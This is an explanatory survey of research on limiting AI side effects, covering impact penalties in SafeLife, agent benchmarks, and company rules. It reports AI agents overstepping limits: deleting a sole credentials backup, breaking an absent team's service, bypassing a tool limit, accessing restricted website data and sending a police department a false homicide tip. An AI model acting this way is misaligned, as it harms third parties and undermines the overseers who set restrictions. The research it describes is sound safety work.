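Researchers tested most of the impact penalties described so far in small simulated rooms with a conveyor belt, a box or a few carpets. The largest test of such a penalty in a game-like world dates from 2020. Many of today's agents are language models that act through files, accounts and websites. Researchers who study their side effects mostly ask whether an agent did something its user hadn't authorised.

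### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its state at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Even simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife, a set of tests that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley published in 2019, puts an agent on such a grid. The agent can move, push crates, create or destroy a living cell beside it, or do nothing. No cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it.

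*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife to test attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals other than the one it was given. The method had worked in gridworlds with dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions.

The agents earned reward for growing grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The grid also contained green cells, which the task reward ignored. To score side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. The score measures how much green would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that disturbed nothing scored 0, and each disturbed pattern added about 4. The agents did not receive this score during training.

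In a world this large, an agent would need too much experience to learn how well it could achieve many random goals, so the researchers used only one. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward, although the researchers had not chosen what it would represent. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation. It spent the remaining 3.9 million learning the task, with a penalty for any action that changed how much auxiliary reward it could get, compared with doing nothing.

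The table compares the result with an agent that learned by the same standard algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grow cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Grow cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Grow cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

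Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the task reward. It can't improve the task score of an agent that already plays perfectly, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them.

Another agent lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the two middle tasks, it caused fewer side effects than the agent with the attainable-utility penalty, but earned less reward. Its penalty was close to the hidden side-effect score in those tasks because little changed on its own. When new cells kept appearing at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. A starting-state baseline would have the same trouble in a marsh, which also changes on its own.

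### What did not carry over

The researchers adjusted their settings only on the first task, and the penalty worked less well on two of the other three. The benefit varied even on the first task, where the penalised agent caused 28% of the unpenalised agent's side effects in the first set of runs and just over half in a second set with nearly the same settings.

Using more auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife it sharply reduced the agent's task reward, from 30.9 points with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Turner and colleagues say this surprised them. The kind of goal mattered too. When they replaced the neural network's number with a random mixture of what was on the screen, the penalty nearly halved side effects in the task with random new cells but had little effect in the other tasks.

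Raising the penalty weight λ made the agent do less, without making its work any cleaner.

| Highest λ during training | Task reward | Side effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.1, the agent caused about 0.07 points of side effects for each point of reward, and at 1 it caused about 0.11. At 5 it stopped moving. So just increasing the weight would not have made this agent more careful, and finding a good weight took trial runs scored with the hidden measure.

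In the main comparison, each agent trained and was tested on the same eight layouts. When every episode had a new layout, as it would for an agent sent into a marsh, the best setting earned the same reward as the agent without a penalty and reduced the side effect score from 5.04 to 3.95. The score fell by about a fifth, compared with nearly half on the eight familiar layouts.

### Damage done while learning

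Turner and colleagues warn that their penalty affects only the agent's final behaviour, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri raise this as an objection to the whole approach. They review attainable utility preservation, relative reachability and the future-task reward, and argue that a method fit for the real world must be safe from the agent's first action there. All three methods need a warm-up period in which the agent learns what it can reach or achieve. What it learns in a simulation may not apply in the real world, but if it warms up in the real world, nothing restrains it in the meantime. A machine that took 100,000 random steps in the marsh to warm up could destroy the nests before its penalty took effect.

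They also object that the methods assume the agent can observe everything relevant. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and small errors in their forecasts grow as they predict further ahead. The future-task reward is affected most because it compares the world with a simulation that has run from the start.

Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, but their first two objections follow from how the methods work, and the SafeLife results with new layouts fit the first. Their third objection is that none of these penalties distinguishes good large effects from bad ones. They raise it because they think people may need an AI to stop other, dangerous AIs. This objection is weaker when the goal is to leave things alone, because stopping dangerous AIs is a separate job that a designer can describe in the task.

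### Favours at an absent team's expense

A language model can learn from its training text that deleting a file destroys it, so it doesn't have to discover this through random exploration. Side effects are also easier to measure in its environment, because files and calendars mostly stay as they are until somebody changes them, and a computer can log every change. An evaluator therefore seldom has to predict what would have happened without the agent, but still has to establish which changes the user wanted, which is harder.

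Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. As the agent works, they raise the penalty's weight after bad outcomes and lower it after good ones.

*The Helpful Agent Problem*, from October 2026, tests a penalty on two agents, here called Alice and Bob, working in a small shared code repository. Each owns some files and may edit only those. If Alice needs a change to Bob's file, she is supposed to ask a reviewer, who rejects changes that would hurt anyone else. After two tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable. Bob can still edit his own file for Alice's benefit, which the researchers call a favour. In risky tasks, the obvious edit breaks a third team's service, and that team is absent and can't object. There is always a safe edit that would also satisfy Alice.

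The agents did each other favours in 59% of the runs, although nobody told them to or rewarded them for it. When the favour was risky, Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe edit and did harm at most 1.4% of the time. The other three models did harm in 25% to 75% of their risky favours, depending on the model and on what had happened while the reviewer was there.

The researchers tried remedies on one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 200 risky tasks for each. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks in which Bob granted a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Harmful favours therefore fell from 68 to 34, and harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. The researchers also tried telling the agents, after a failure, either which files had recently changed or exactly which edit had broken the absent team's service.

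| Remedy | Favours granted | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback listing changed files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback naming the harmful edit | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The researchers say the penalty works partly by reducing cooperation, but these counts suggest that this effect was small. If Bob had granted 141 favours and been as careless as before, about 62 would have done harm, so granting fewer favours accounts for only about 6 of the 34 avoided harms. The other 28 or so came from choosing safer edits. Feedback naming the harmful edit prevented about as much harm and left Alice with more help. Both remedies depend on someone having written tests that fail when an edit harms the absent team, and no such tests exist for a marsh.

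A plain rule prevented harm better than either. When the researchers told agents to edit only what their own task required, favours stopped completely, but Alice then couldn't finish tasks that needed Bob's file. A rule that limited only whom agents could ask did much less. Agents told to send requests only to the reviewer obeyed, but Bob read the requests in the shared channel and acted on many of them anyway, and just as many risky favours did harm.

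### Teaching small agents what their tools change

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, give agents information that would have to be inferred to compute an impact penalty. Each tool in their simulated office is labeled by its effect: it only calculates, reads information, makes changes that people can correct later, or makes changes that nobody can take back. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it belongs in the last group because the label depends on consequences and the recipient can't unread the message.

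Each label comes with a rule, such as reading a record before changing it or getting the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible. A program replays the agent's actions to check whether it followed the rules. Before training, one small model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in the standard test. Training on examples of good conduct raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen.

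The safe habits carried over only partly to new tools. The model hadn't seen the labels during training, so it had learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools. It often failed to ask before using an equally irreversible tool with a different name. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model against examples of bad actions, but this added nothing to what it had learned from the good ones. This result gives some reason to doubt that a penalty will teach an agent restraint, although their method differs from deducting points for impact.

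Someone also has to label the tools correctly. A tool that opens a sluice might be labeled as making correctable changes because the agent can close the sluice again, but closing it would not restore any nests that flooded in the meantime.

### Counting changes nobody asked for

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents do more than they were asked when the request is harmless. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares the agent's actual changes with that list. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorised change, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, though an ordinary test would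 record them as successes.

More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two emails with that title. The agent should ask which one, and any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. On these tasks, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. On the other tasks, they overstepped in about 8% of runs, for instance by commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. They overstepped about twice as often when records depended on one another or on records in other tools. The models were older than those in the favours study, so current rates may differ.

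SABench's designers point out that it measures whether an agent's actions were permitted, not how much damage they did. An unnecessary comment and a cancelled series of meetings both count as violations. Wilderness managers make the same choice when they count every trammeling action equally.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in 500 scenarios with traps. In one, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of some access credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup. A run counts as overeager if the agent triggers any trap, so the measure misses damage the researchers didn't foresee.

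Some scenarios included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when it had this paragraph, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. Qu and colleagues consider the paragraph a flaw in the test design, because an agent that can read the boundary doesn't need to infer it. The result is good news for users, since stating a limit works. But they still have to think of the limit, which brings back the difficulty of listing everything the agent should leave alone.

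The software around the model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The most restrained product was OpenHands, which asks before continuing. An agency that wants a cautious agent might therefore gain more from changing when the agent must stop and ask than from changing the model.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did outside simulations. During tests and internal use, models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that a site had restricted, and bypassed a limit on one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)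 reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. The company has since cut off live web access during its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

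In several of these cases, the models worked around a restriction when they could have stopped and told whoever set the task that they were stuck. A restriction on a website is much better evidence of what people want than an undrained marsh, because somebody put the restriction there on purpose. The models needed to treat an obstacle as a reason to stop, which doesn't require inferring anyone's preferences from the state of the world.

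An impact penalty might have missed the false tip, which added one message to a police inbox. That is a tiny change by almost any physical measure, and it barely affects what the model can do later. It matters because detectives may spend time on it. However, a penalty that counts gains in ability would apply to reaching restricted data, because new access lets an agent do more.

### OpenAI's written rules

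Developers also use written instructions to tell models to limit side effects. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells models to take extra care with tools that can have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It lists "controlling side effects" among the ways to reduce harm when a model understands a task but carries it out wrongly. For misunderstandings, such as deleting every file when a user asks for a tidier desktop, it recommends that the model ask questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

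Such rules can refer to purposes and permissions, which the impact formulas leave out. A model that understands the instruction can tell that breaking eggs is part of making an omelette. But "extra care" has no numerical weight like λ, so the model has to judge how much of the task to give up for safety. OpenAI also says that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

The rule that a model should default to inaction when two of the highest-level principles conflict is close to a no-op baseline. This is sensible when a model is deciding whether to answer a question, but less clearly safe when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, because stopping could leave both copies incomplete.

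### Whether anything counts if nobody owns or uses it

Suppose a council asks an agent to buy compost for its parks, and the cheapest supplier digs peat from a remote bog that nobody owns or visits. The council has authorised the purchase, the agent changes no record it shouldn't, and no other team's service breaks. The digging destroys the bog, but the agent has done nothing wrong by the standards of the favours study and both benchmarks, which concern harm to the people, property and permissions in a scenario.

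Tests of permission protect some unused things by accident. If an agent deletes a calendar entry from 2009 that nobody will ever read again, SABench counts that the same as deleting tomorrow's meeting, but only because the user didn't authorise the deletion. In the tidy-up scenario, the junk files are there for the agent to delete, and the backup matters because people need the credentials in it.

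SafeLife comes closer to giving weight to something unused. Nobody in the game owns the green cells, the task has no use for them, and the score counts any departure from how they would have developed on their own. But Turner and colleagues use the score as a stand-in for the designers' true reward, which they define to include people's preferences about the green patterns. The training penalty, which doesn't refer to green cells, protects a pattern only if destroying it changes how much auxiliary reward the agent could get, so it wouldn't protect a rare moss that had no effect on that amount.

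*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a recent theoretical paper, makes the dependence on people explicit. It rates an agent on a scale between two values, both set by the designer's preferences. One is the value of the world with no agent, and the other is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If these were 100 and 0, an agent that left a value of 20 would have destroyed 80% of what people had to lose. The paper compares a misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to hurt the animals in it. Under its definition, though, the loss of a rainforest would be catastrophic only to the extent that the designer valued the forest.

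HarvestBench, which tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals, is an exception, but it covers animals, not bogs. A similar test for the bog would be easy to build. The scenario could include a second supplier that sells garden-waste compost at a higher price, and state that nobody will ever visit the bog or miss it. Raising the price difference step by step would show how much the agent would spend to spare the bog. It is harder to say what the agent should do. If it paid more without asking, it would spend the council's money on something the council never requested, which is close to the overreach that SABench counts. It could instead tell the council where the peat comes from and let the council choose.
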